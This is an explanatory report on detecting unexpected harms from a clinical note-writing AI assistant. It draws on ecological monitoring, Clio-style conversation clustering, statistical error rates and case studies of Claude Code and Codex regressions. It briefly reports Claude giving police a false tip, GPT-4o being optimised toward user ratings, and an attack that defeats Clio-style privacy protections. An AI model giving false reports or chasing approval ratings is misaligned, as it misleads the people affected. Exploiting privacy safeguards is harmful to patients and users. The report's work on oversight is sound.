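Keeping data in case they become useful conflicts with a basic principle of European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific purposes, to take no more than those purposes need, and to delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them. The regulation permits longer storage for scientific research and statistics if the organisation adds safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Health data need a further legal justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research. Truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but a conversation between a patient and a doctor is very hard to anonymise.

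US federal health privacy rules let a clinic use its own patients' records to assess and improve the quality of its care without asking each patient. If the main aim is research to produce general knowledge, the clinic normally needs the patients' permission or a waiver from a review board. A clinic may also share records for research or quality work after removing names and most other direct identifiers, if the recipient signs an agreement on how it will use them. State laws may add rules, particularly about recording conversations.

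The colonoscopy studies show that useful records can be kept lawfully. Norway's registry operates under a licence from the national data protection authority. It does not need patients' consent, but it informs them in writing and lets them opt out, as Pedersen and colleagues explain. The Polish researchers used no information that could identify a patient, and their review board exempted the study from review. Both the registry and the Polish study relied on a few facts about each procedure, which are much less sensitive than a recording.

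The clinics could take the same approach and keep different material for different lengths of time. Monthly totals for each clinic are unlikely to identify anyone unless the counts are very small, so the group could keep them indefinitely. It might keep coded drafts and signed notes for five years under a written research plan, and recordings of consenting patients for only a few months. Patients who agree to be recorded may be those with the least to hide, so the recordings would be least useful for studying what patients hold back.

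## Choosing indicators and sources of reports

The clinics can use an archive to answer questions later, but someone has to notice a problem first, and that depends on which figures the group checks every month. Sparrow, Edwards and colleagues, in *Effective ecological monitoring requires a multi-scaled approach*, point out that even open-ended monitoring needs a chosen set of variables, because nobody can measure every attribute of a landscape. The clinics could follow perhaps ten figures, and they want ones that would change even if the cause were one nobody had thought of.

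### What makes an indicator likely to catch a surprise

An indicator that measures something close to what people care about has a good chance of detecting an unpredicted harm, because a serious harm will usually affect it in some way. Suppose the clinics count patients who come back within two weeks about the same problem. That count could rise if the software left out allergies, if patients held back symptoms, or if something else went wrong with their care, whereas a count of misspelt drug names would detect only that one kind of error.

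An indicator that combines many causes can miss a small effect because it also includes the chance variation in all of them. If patients come back after 8% of visits, the group has 8,000 returns a month. Suppose the software causes 100 worse decisions a month and half of them bring the patient back. The total rises to 8,050, but chance alone typically moves it by about 85, so nobody would notice the increase. The share of notes that mention heavy drinking would change much more if patients stopped talking about alcohol, but few other problems would affect it.

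A good indicator also responds early and is easy to measure repeatedly. Doctors may start signing drafts unread within weeks, while the harm to patients could take years to appear. Gardner (2008) describes choosing which species to monitor as a trade-off between how well they reflect the state of an ecosystem and how feasible they are to sample.

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international review of the world's ecosystems, drew up a similar list, which GreenFacts reproduces in *Box 1.4. Criteria for Effective Ecological Indicators*. An indicator should be sensitive enough to detect important changes, but not so sensitive that natural variability masks them. It should also be based on a well-understood model of the system. This last criterion suits targeted monitoring better than monitoring for unpredicted effects, which are usually missing from the model.

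*Challenges in the development and use of ecological indicators* (Dale and Beyeler, 2001) distinguishes three uses of indicators: assessing the condition of the environment, warning of change, and diagnosing its cause. Indicators used to detect unpredicted effects don't have to diagnose the cause. At Mountaineer, the carcasses showed that something was wrong, and a new study then examined the cause.

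### How ecological indicators have misled people

According to High Country News, guidelines from 1982 required the US Forest Service to use indicator species to find out whether logging and other activities were damaging its land. The northern spotted owl was the indicator for old-growth forest in the Northwest, and the mountain quail for chaparral. The assumption was that if the owl was thriving, so were the other animals that needed old trees.

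Landres, Verner and Thomas argued in *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species* (1988) that it is unsafe to infer how other species are faring from an indicator species. They cite a comparison of 19 bird species in managed and undisturbed old-growth forest in Oregon. The researchers sorted the birds into five guilds, which are groups that use the same kind of resource. Species in the same guild should be the most likely to respond alike, but they did so in only one guild, which contained just two species. In each of the other four, some species were more common in the type of forest where others were scarcer.

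The size of a population can be a misleading guide to its future. Lindenmayer, Woinarski and colleagues (2020) warn in *A checklist of attributes for effective monitoring of threatened species* that the survival of long-lived adults can hide a failure to breed, as in some populations of orcas. Genetic variety among mountain pygmy possums at one Australian site fell much faster than their numbers did. The clinics could make the same mistake if they judged the software by the work of their experienced doctors, who might go on working well while trainees never learned to take a patient's history.

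Measuring a whole community avoids relying on one species, but a total can stay steady while its parts change. In Australian desert springs, three survey methods produced similar counts of invertebrate species but different estimates of how common particular species were. Landres and colleagues raise a related objection to indices that combine several measurements, since different combinations can produce the same score. An overall quality score for visit notes would have this flaw if fewer spelling mistakes could offset more missing diagnoses.

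Physical quantities are often the easiest to measure consistently, but they may be poor indicators of effects on living things. A soil survey around Southern Indian Lake would not have indicated that pike would become unfit for sale. Inferring physical conditions from living things can also fail. Landres and colleagues note that the amount of metal in an animal may depend on how easily the metal moves through the food chain, rather than directly on how much is in the environment.

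The practical lesson is to choose indicators that would fail for different reasons, and to report each one separately.

### Five layers of data about an AI system

| Layer | What the clinics could measure | An effect it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Failures, delays, length of drafts, number of edits | A fluent draft that leaves out the patient's drinking |
| Samples of conversations | Subjects that come up, and differences between the conversation and the draft | Something the patient decided not to say |
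| Users' behaviour over time | How long each doctor spends on a draft, month by month | A loss of skill that appears only when the software is off |
| Outcomes outside the system | Prescriptions, referrals, return visits | Harm to a patient who has moved to another clinic |
| Effects on people who never use it | Queries from hospital doctors who receive the clinics' referral letters | A change in the clinics' own doctors that leaves the letters looking normal |

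Data further down the table are closer to what people care about, but they are harder to collect and to link to the software. An organisation that relies only on logs will know how much people use a product but very little about how it affects them.

How often people use an AI system for a task is also a poor guide to how much the task matters. Anthropic studied 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research, and data analysis made up 33.7% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But scientists who answered a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results. Someone who monitored only the most common use could miss a change in how scientists choose their problems.

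Interviews can reveal some effects that usage logs don't contain. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries. A lawyer in Israel who reviews contracts with AI feared losing the ability to read them without it. In the logs, that lawyer would look like a satisfied regular customer. An American technical support specialist said they had lost their job because their employer wanted to replace them with an AI system. That system's logs would contain only the requests it handled. Everyone in the study used Claude and chose to take part, so the interviews can't show how common either experience is. They also leave out people who lost work to AI and never use it.

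### Grouping conversations without reading them

Samples of conversations are the most promising layer for finding the unexpected, but reading them invades privacy and takes too long. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to get round both problems. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
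2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups, known as clusters. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
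3. A language model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. It also arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings.
4. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the summaries and removes any cluster that contains private information.

Analysts see the titles, summaries and counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) in each. The clinics have 100,000 visits a month. Doctor's visits are longer than those conversations, but processing them would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars a month.

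Clio's clearest success was finding a pattern that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a coordinated network, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks it had not anticipated, both after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and before that year's US elections. There is less evidence that Clio found any such risks. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned.

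In 2025 Anthropic studied how students and workers use Claude with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool to investigate their own questions, each with a sample of about 250,000 conversations. Researchers at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. METR is estimating how much time coding tools save, so Anthropic drew METR's sample from before and after a model release to let it compare usage.

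#### How accurate and how private the method is

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they already knew. The tool sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad headings. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because some headings overlapped. Reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects left some subjects out. This is a serious weakness for the clinics, because a patient may raise three problems in one visit and mention drinking only in passing.

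Before any processing, about 10% of a sample of 5,000 conversations contained private information. The first summaries reduced this to about 1.5%, and an automated checker found none in the final descriptions. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical conversations and a local copy of the system to show that protections of this kind can fail against a determined attacker. Anthropic asked an outside team to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not do so, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The clinics do not need to publish their results, so they could treat even the summaries as confidential.

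#### What the clusters leave out

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation ended. A question about painkillers looks the same whether the user has a bad back or plans an overdose. Clio is also unsuited to detecting rare events, however serious, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.002% of them, or about five, broke the company's election rules. A rise to ten the following week could easily be chance.

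The wording of a question can produce reports of problems that don't exist. If researchers ask the model to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise in all of them. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", and warns that the model's descriptions tend to overstate harm. The published accuracy figures apply only to topics, so they don't support judgments about how Claude behaved or how users felt. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford researchers' questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

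Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a topic that seems to have doubled since last month may only have been merged with a similar one. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The clinics could therefore use open-ended clusters to discover that drafts leave out alcohol, and then answer a yes-or-no question about alcohol for every conversation in each month's sample.

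### Complaints, staff notes and other reports

People also notice things that nobody chose to measure, as the maintenance crews did at Mountaineer. Their reports are a second source of evidence, with different weaknesses from the measurements.

Most people who could report a problem don't. The best measurements come from medicine. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The rate for AI products could be higher or lower. Research that Rao and colleagues cite suggests people stay silent when reporting takes too much effort or when they don't know they can report. A participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

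A low reporting rate matters less if one report is enough to start an investigation. If 100 patients notice an effect and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With ten patients, it is 18%. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how common the effect is, because the reporting rate is unknown and can change after a single news story. If an effect is invisible, like mercury in a fish, exposing more people to it does not make a report more likely.

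The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run a database of incident reports from many organisations, but each database has its own criteria, so their totals are not comparable. One workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", and changes in coverage could distort a trend. If 1,000 incidents happen each year and journalists cover 2% of them in one year and 4% in the next, the yearly count in a database built from news stories will double from 20 to 40 even though the number of incidents has not changed. Newspapers also could not have reported Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police until Anthropic discovered it.

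Rao and colleagues also say that a harm spread thinly across thousands of people, such as the 100 worse decisions a month at the clinics, is hard to record. A database is more useful to the clinics as a source of ideas about what to check. If another clinic group has reported that notes mixed up two patients, the 40 clinics can check for the same fault.

Outside researchers can ask questions that an organisation has not thought of or would rather not ask. In one year of sampling, Kelly and Schindler found pollution that an industry-funded programme had not established in a decade. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR. Both cases depended on access, to the river in the first and to the company's records in the second. A researcher who sees only what a developer publishes does not have this kind of access.

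Residents often know what is normal, which is different from knowing that something has gone wrong. Before the flooding, the fishermen at Southern Indian Lake could have told the assessors which basins held low-grade whitefish. Receptionists and long-serving nurses at the clinics have this kind of knowledge, and interviewing them before the launch would record it while it is fresh.

### Obstacles to choosing well

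Participants in the NIST workshops named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as a major difficulty. The clinics' software logs every draft but does not record when a patient stays silent, so a monitoring plan that starts from the available data will cover almost nothing except the drafts. To counter this, the group can first list what patients and doctors care about, then look for data.

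Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. OpenAI had this problem when it both trained GPT-4o on users' ratings and judged it by them. Ecologists have had a similar problem, since managing a forest for one indicator species may preserve only the conditions that species needs. At the clinics, a review begins if doctors sign more than 90% of drafts unedited, but a doctor can avoid it by changing one comma in each note. Pairing this figure with one that is harder to manipulate, such as the time doctors spend on a draft, would help, as would keeping both out of decisions about pay.

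Developers and deployers each see only part of what happens. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they share that information, which privacy promises or the law may prevent. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers, so a clinic could learn nothing from it about software like its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise in which data stay in storage the customer controls while safeguards still check for misuse. Anthropic wants this partly because someone using a stolen customer login is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But the arrangement is meant to catch misuse, not effects such as a doctor gradually ceasing to read drafts.

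Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run a copy of the published files without the developer's knowledge. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A large deployer may be able to see everything on its own computers, so the clinics could monitor an assistant built on an open-weight model as well as any other. But if thousands of small organisations each ran a copy, two or three worse decisions a month would go unnoticed at each of them, and no company would hold the combined records. Surveys, health statistics and incident reports would then be the main ways to detect the effect.

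### Ten indicators and two report channels for the clinics

| Indicator | Why the clinics should include it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that doctors sign unedited | It can rise within weeks if doctors stop reading closely | Better drafts also raise it |
| Typical time between opening a draft and signing it | Changing a comma does little to disguise a quick glance | Interruptions lengthen it |
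| Length of signed notes | It reacts to omissions, padding and new habits | Omissions and padding can cancel out |
| Length of visits | It may react to any change in how doctors and patients talk | Busy months shorten it |
| Shares of notes that record heavy drinking, drug use, low mood and violence at home, counted separately | They fall if patients hold back or the software leaves things out | Doctors may start recording these elsewhere |
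| Differences between conversation and draft, grouped by topic | They can reveal a kind of omission that nobody listed | Patients who consent to recording may have the least to hide |
| Prescriptions, tests and referrals per 100 visits, counted separately | They reveal changes in doctors' decisions, whatever the cause | Seasonal illness moves all three |
| Return visits within two weeks for the same problem | This is the closest of the ten to patients' health | Chance variation hides small harms |
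| Share of patients who say in an anonymous survey that they held something back | No other figure covers what patients never said | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Queries from hospitals and pharmacies about letters and prescriptions | They come from people who never use the software | Busy staff may fix a mistake without calling |

Software can calculate most of these from existing records, so reviewing them should fit into the 10 hours a month that the group set aside for its totals. The survey and the grouped differences need more work and could run every three months. If 1% of visits go into the archive, it will gain 3,000 conversations in that time. If the group discards any topic with fewer than 25 conversations to protect patients, an omission would have to affect about one visit in 120 to appear, so a fault in one visit in a thousand would stay hidden.

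Staff should be able to report an observation in less than a minute. A link on the appointment screen could open a blank box with the question "What has changed?", so that staff can mention things nobody would put in a formal complaint. One named person should read the notes from all 40 clinics every week. One nurse's impression that patients now rarely mention their drinking means little alone, but a good deal more if nurses at three other clinics have written the same thing. That person should also reply to every note, because people soon stop writing if nobody answers.

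The other channel, for patients and outsiders, could be a phone number and an email address on every visit summary and referral letter. A pharmacist who keeps receiving odd prescriptions has no access to the clinics' appointment screen. Without a published contact, the pharmacist would have no obvious place to complain, much like the people affected by Claude's false tip.

The group can estimate how well the staff channel works by counting how many clinics report a fault that the group already knows about. Suppose the software stops working for an afternoon at 20 clinics and staff at only six of them report it. The reporting rate for an obvious failure is then 30% of clinics, and it will almost certainly be lower for a subtle change. A lack of reports would then be weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and the group should use more of its 20 hours of open-ended conversations to call the clinics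 that never send reports.

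## Telling a real change from noise and finding its cause

The clinics' ten indicators will change every month, even if the software has no effect. Someone reading them can mistake chance variation for a real change (a false alarm, or Type I error) or overlook a real change (a missed effect, or Type II error). A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

### Who pays for each mistake

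By convention, researchers report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than 5% of the time. This caps the risk of a false alarm at 5% but puts no limit on the risk of a missed effect. Of the surveyed fisheries and aquatic science papers that found no significant effect, Peterman (1990) reports in *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management*, 98% did not state the chance of missing a real one, yet 52% drew conclusions as if no effect existed.

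Monitoring reports for development projects had the same weakness. Mapstone's *Scalable Decision Rules for Environmental Impact Studies* describes many unpublished reports that found no impact. In nearly all of them, the chance of missing a change of 80% to 100% was at least 40%.

A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, who may have to stop work for no reason, while a missed effect hurts the environment and the people who depend on it. Under the 5% rule, a developer who takes fewer samples keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% and raises only the risk of a missed effect. Mapstone points out that a developer who doesn't care about the environment therefore benefits most from cheap, insensitive monitoring.

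Fairweather (1991), in *Statistical power and design requirements for environmental monitoring*, argues that missed effects can also do more harm than false alarms. A false alarm wastes effort only until someone discovers the mistake, while a missed effect goes on doing damage that someone must eventually repair. This assumes that people discover false alarms, but Mapstone suspects that a developer would find it harder to prove a false alarm than others would to prove a missed effect, so a needless restriction could last a long time too.

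### Setting error rates by their costs

Mapstone proposes that the parties first agree on the smallest effect that matters, without considering what it would cost to detect. They then estimate k, the ratio of the cost of a missed effect to the cost of a false alarm. The test must satisfy α = kβ, where α is the risk of a false alarm and β is the risk of missing the agreed effect. If a missed effect would cost twice as much as a false alarm, the parties accept a risk of a false alarm twice as high as the risk of a miss. If nobody can estimate the costs, Mapstone would treat them as equal.

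His worked example is an invented factory that discharges waste near a rocky shore in Australia. The parties want to know whether seaweed cover falls by 30 percentage points more there than at similar sites. They agree on a 2% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a missed effect, partly because they expect the waste to be harmless and a stoppage would cost workers their pay. After a year of baseline data, they learn they need eight comparison sites instead of five. Keeping five would make both risks about 2.5 times as large, so the company has its own reason to pay for the extra three.

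Under the clinics' current rule, reviewers check 420 notes a month and investigate when the number with errors is more than two standard errors above normal. They normally find errors in 2% of notes, so they investigate when at least 15 notes have errors.

| Investigate at | False alarms if nothing changes | Chance of missing a doubling that month | Costs that would justify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
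| 15 errors | One every 42 months | 29% | A false alarm costs 12 times as much as a miss |
| 13 errors | One a year | 14% | A false alarm costs 1.7 times as much |
| 12 errors | One every 7 months | 9% | A miss costs 1.6 times as much |
| 10 errors | One every 3 months | 3% | A miss costs 12 times as much |

Suppose a false alarm takes 20 hours of staff time, and missing a doubling leads to 20 additional worse decisions before the next count. By Mapstone's formula, the current rule gives the lost hours 12 times as much weight as the worse decisions, which few doctors would agree with.

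The main objection, which Mapstone raises himself, is that the two losses may be of different kinds, such as money and genetic diversity. He expects that converting everything into money would favour short-term development. His method also takes more work, and the parties may reopen the agreement whenever politics or managers change. He replies that the parties already have these arguments, but only after the data are in, when it is too late to improve the study.

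The formula also leaves out how likely the effect is. In most months errors at the clinics don't double, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. A doubling missed in one month will also probably show up in the next. Both points favour a stricter rule than one based on the costs alone. Investigating at 13 errors would be a reasonable compromise, since it would catch 86% of doublings in the first month, with about one false alarm a year.

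### What a clean sample still allows

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen notes and find no serious harm. If one note in 1,000 were seriously harmful, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 100 harmful notes a month across the group. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit: when a sample contains no cases, the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the sample size.

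Rarer effects need far larger samples. An effect in one note of every 10,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 5,000 (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 notes. That would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes per note, or six years at the clinics' pace of 420 notes a month.

Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful note they read. If they recognise only half, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 500 even though they found no harmful notes among the 3,000.

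When a test finds nothing, it is better to report a range, as the rule of three does, than to calculate the test's power afterwards. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, criticise such after-the-fact power calculations, which Peterman and Fairweather had both recommended. In their example, a study estimates an effect of 2, just short of significance, with a 95% range from about 0 to 4. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of 4, so the power calculation suggests an effect that large is unlikely. But 4 lies inside the range, so the data have not ruled it out. Power calculations are still useful for planning a study.

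Hoenig and Heisey recommend an equivalence test for showing that an effect is negligible. The clinics would first decide what increase in errors is too small to matter, say 5 per 1,000 notes. They could call the software's effect negligible only if the whole range of plausible effects fell within 5 per 1,000 of zero. A small sample gives a range too wide to pass, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says the product is harmless. Peterman wanted to put the same burden on industry.

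### Watching 200 indicators at once

If the group tracks five figures at each of its 40 clinics, it has 200 indicators. Testing each one monthly at the 5% level produces an average of ten false alarms a month when nothing has changed. A real change would be one of about 11 alarms that month.

Groundwater regulators have dealt for decades with the false alarms that come from running many tests. According to ASTM (2017), a standards organisation, operators of waste sites may test for 10 to 50 or more substances in each of 5 to 100 or more wells. With 500 independent tests, even a 1% false alarm rate per test gives a 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

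The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends designing contamination tests so that a whole site has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year. In its example, testing 40 substances in 20 wells twice a year makes 1,600 tests, so each test can have a false alarm rate of only 0.00625%. A rate that low makes real contamination harder to detect, so the EPA advises operators to formally test perhaps 10 to 15 reliable substances and only measure the others.

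This advice suits landfills because leaking chemicals usually appear together, so testing for one can replace testing for several. But an unpredicted effect of software might change only one indicator, which a shorter list could miss. Shortening the list also helps little when baseline data are plentiful. With 1,600 tests, a change has to be about 3.8 times its typical chance error to count, and testing 10 substances instead of 40 lowers that threshold only to 3.5. The clinics could drop indicators that duplicate one another, but they have little statistical reason to drop the rest.

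#### Checking again with new data

Retesting is the simplest remedy. The group treats its ten or so alarms as provisional and tests only those indicators again on the following month's data. On average, chance alone would produce only 0.5 alarms that recur in the second round. The second test must use new data because the old data would repeat the same fluke. Retesting delays confirmation by a month and reduces power. If each test detects a real change 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

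EPA has a simpler rule for substances that nobody has ever detected at a site. If one appears at a measurable level in a sample and again in a repeat sample, EPA counts the finding as confirmed. The clinics could apply the same rule to kinds of error they have never seen. One note that mixes up two patients may be a one-off, but a second from a different clinic would justify an investigation.

#### Limiting the share of false discoveries

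An organisation can also accept some false alarms and limit their share of its findings. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. For each indicator, an analyst calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep false alarms to about 10% of the findings from 200 indicators, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.0005, the next with 0.001, and so on in equal steps. The analyst then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that indicator and every indicator with a smaller p-value.

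The share of false leads the group should accept depends on what it will do in response. If following up a lead takes an hour with a clinic's records, the group could accept half its leads being false. It would want a much lower share before withdrawing the software.

#### Adding up small changes

A small, lasting change may not look unusual in any single month. If errors rose from 2% of notes to 2.5%, reviewers would find about two more errors a month, but the monthly count typically varies by three by chance. Over a year, they would find 25 more errors, while the yearly count typically varies by ten.

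A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, helps reveal a lasting rise in errors. Each month the analyst adds the number of errors above normal to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. The total stays low while errors are normal and climbs if they rise and stay high. The reset keeps a run of unusually good months from hiding a later rise. By contrast, EPA's *Part III. Detection Monitoring Tests* (2009) warns that a simple comparison of averages can miss contamination that begins late in the period and is still rising.

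The chart depends on a correct baseline, since a small error in it also accumulates. The clinics can test any of these rules on records from before the launch, when the software could not have caused any of the alarms.

In *Experimenting with the past to improve environmental monitoring programs*, White and Bahlai recommend reusing old data in a similar way. They cut long records into shorter pieces to see how often a short study would have reached the wrong answer. In a long-running farm experiment on ploughing, more than a third of the pieces shorter than ten years showed a statistically significant trend in the wrong direction. Even a confirmed trend at the clinics could therefore be part of a longer natural swing.

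#### Unexpected pairs of product and complaint

Drug regulators receive reports of side effects but rarely know how many people took each drug, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a national database holds 200 reports about the note-writing assistant, and 12 of them (6%) mention missing allergies. Of 3,000 reports about other clinic software, 30 (1%) mention missing allergies. The proportional reporting ratio is 6% divided by 1%, or 6.

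A computer can calculate this ratio for every pair of product and complaint, so nobody has to suspect a pair beforehand. But small counts can produce extreme ratios. One report among the 200 and one among the 3,000 would give a ratio of 15. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues suggested following up a pair only if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a large enough departure from chance. Other methods adjust ratios based on few reports towards 1.

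Publicity can hide a real signal. If a news story led 800 people to complain about the assistant's price, the 12 allergy reports would fall from 6% to 1.2% of all reports about the assistant, and the ratio would drop from 6 to 1.2. The method also depends on how people classify complaints. A problem that fits no category ends up under "other", so someone still has to read those reports.

### Effects nobody has described

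Statistical power depends on the size of the effect, the size of the sample, the natural variability of the data and the false alarm rate. The clinics can specify all four when they are looking for a fall from 4% to 3% in the share of visits where drinking is recorded. For an effect nobody has thought of, they don't know which indicator would change, in which direction or by how much, so they can't calculate power. Mapstone would call this kind of monitoring exploration, because it does not test a hypothesis.

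EPA had a milder form of the problem. It knew which chemicals to look for but often not how large an increase would be dangerous, so its regulations set no minimum statistical power. In its guidance, EPA instead expresses the increase in standard deviations of the normal variation. Each year, a test should have at least a 55% to 60% chance of detecting an increase of three standard deviations, and at least an 80% to 85% chance of detecting an increase of four.

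The clinics could set a similar standard for every indicator they track. They would then know how well they would detect a change in one of those indicators, but not how likely an unknown effect is to change any of them.

### From an anomaly to its cause

A real change may still have nothing to do with the project. In 1974 the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed removing rock from a harbour near Boston so that deeper tankers could use it. The main economic case was the savings from using fewer, larger ships. Culhane checked the result in his audit of 29 American projects, which Environment Canada published. From 1969 to 1975, 30 to 50 ships that needed at least 30 feet of water arrived each year. From 1978 to 1981, after the deepening, only 15 to 25 arrived each year, while the number of shallow-draft tankers rose.

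Fewer deep tankers came after the channel was deepened because their main customer, a power station, had closed at about the same time, not because of the deepening. Before the work, those tankers had been reaching the station's wharf at high tide. The remaining customers were fuel depots farther upriver, which large ships could not easily reach.

A before-and-after comparison would have made the dredging look like the cause. Even a BACI comparison with another harbour could have failed, because the closure affected only this one. The explanation came from knowing who the ships' customers were.

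Investigators at a coastal landfill described by EPA blamed the wrong cause at first. The groundwater conducted electricity much better in the wells downstream of the site than in the single upstream well, a sign of dissolved salts, so they concluded that the landfill was polluting it. Further testing showed even higher readings in the nearby river, where tides mixed in sea water. Salty river water had probably seeped into the downstream wells but not the upstream one.

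When an indicator moves, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and those that could show the change is not real. For the fall in recorded drinking, the clinics could work through them in this order:

| Check | What the clinics would do | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Find out if the form or the counting method changed, and count a sample of notes by hand | A hand count of 4% means the fall is not real |
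| Model or version | Compare the date of the fall with the update log, and run the old version on stored conversations | If the old version mentions drinking more often, an update is probably responsible |
| Mix of users | Compare patients of the same age and sex before and after | Steady rates within each group mean that the patients changed |
| Outside events | Look at clinics that have not started using the software | A similar fall there points to a wider cause |
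| Dose and timing | Compare heavy and light use, and each clinic's starting date | A fall that follows each launch and is largest where use is heaviest points to the software |
| Reversal | Switch the software off for a month at clinics chosen by lot | Recovery only at those clinics is strong evidence against the software |

A shift in the mix of patients can substantially change an overall rate. Suppose doctors record heavy drinking in 6% of men's visits and 2% of women's. If half the visits are by men, the overall rate is 4%. If men's share falls to a quarter, the rate drops to 3%, even though neither patients nor doctors are behaving differently.

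Switching the software off to see whether the figures recover provides strong evidence, but the result is easy to misread. If the group switches it off only at the clinics with the worst figures, those clinics will probably improve anyway, because an extreme month is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Choosing the clinics at random avoids this problem. If the figures don't recover, the software may still be the cause, since a doctor who has stopped asking about alcohol may not start again within a month.

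### Two investigations of AI programming tools

The faults that led users to complain about Claude Code in spring 2026 were in the software around the models. Simon Willison's summary of Anthropic's findings stresses that the models themselves were not to blame, although a worse model was an obvious possible explanation. One clue was that an instruction to write less affected three models at once, according to Anthropic. When several models get worse on the same day, the cause is probably something they share.

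A user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile measured the decline from outside Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but it closely matched the symptoms. Records of what users experienced can therefore establish that something changed before anyone knows why.

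OpenAI had a harder case in autumn 2025, when users said that its programming tool, Codex, had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September, but the company's main product figures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used, and engineers traced individual complaints to the exact hardware involved.

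The team ruled out web search and recent changes to the model's instructions as causes. It found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that the tool lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised long conversations. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that several small faults and shifts in behaviour had combined, and found no single large cause.

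It had missed a fault that was large for the people it affected. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced severe slowdowns to a security change released on 1 October. The change removed settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software or use a graphics processor. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. OpenAI fixed the fault and acknowledged slowdowns of more than tenfold.

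This fault did not exist in September, so it can't explain complaints from that month, but it could explain some of the later ones. In October the team looked into reports that tasks were taking too long, found no general slowdown, and noticed the model retrying tasks with longer time limits. The team attributed this to the model's persistence. The missing settings may have slowed some of those tasks, though nobody has shown that they did.

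The team had tested every version since before the faulty release, but the fault appeared only on computers set up in particular ways. It also took effect before most of the tool's logging began, and produced no warning. Investigators who don't find a clear cause should therefore list the versions, setups and groups of users they tested, so that the next person to report a problem can see what nobody has checked.

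## Making sure that findings lead to action

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common until 1984. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline, and scientists monitored the bat intensively from 2004. They recorded its last call on 26 August 2009.

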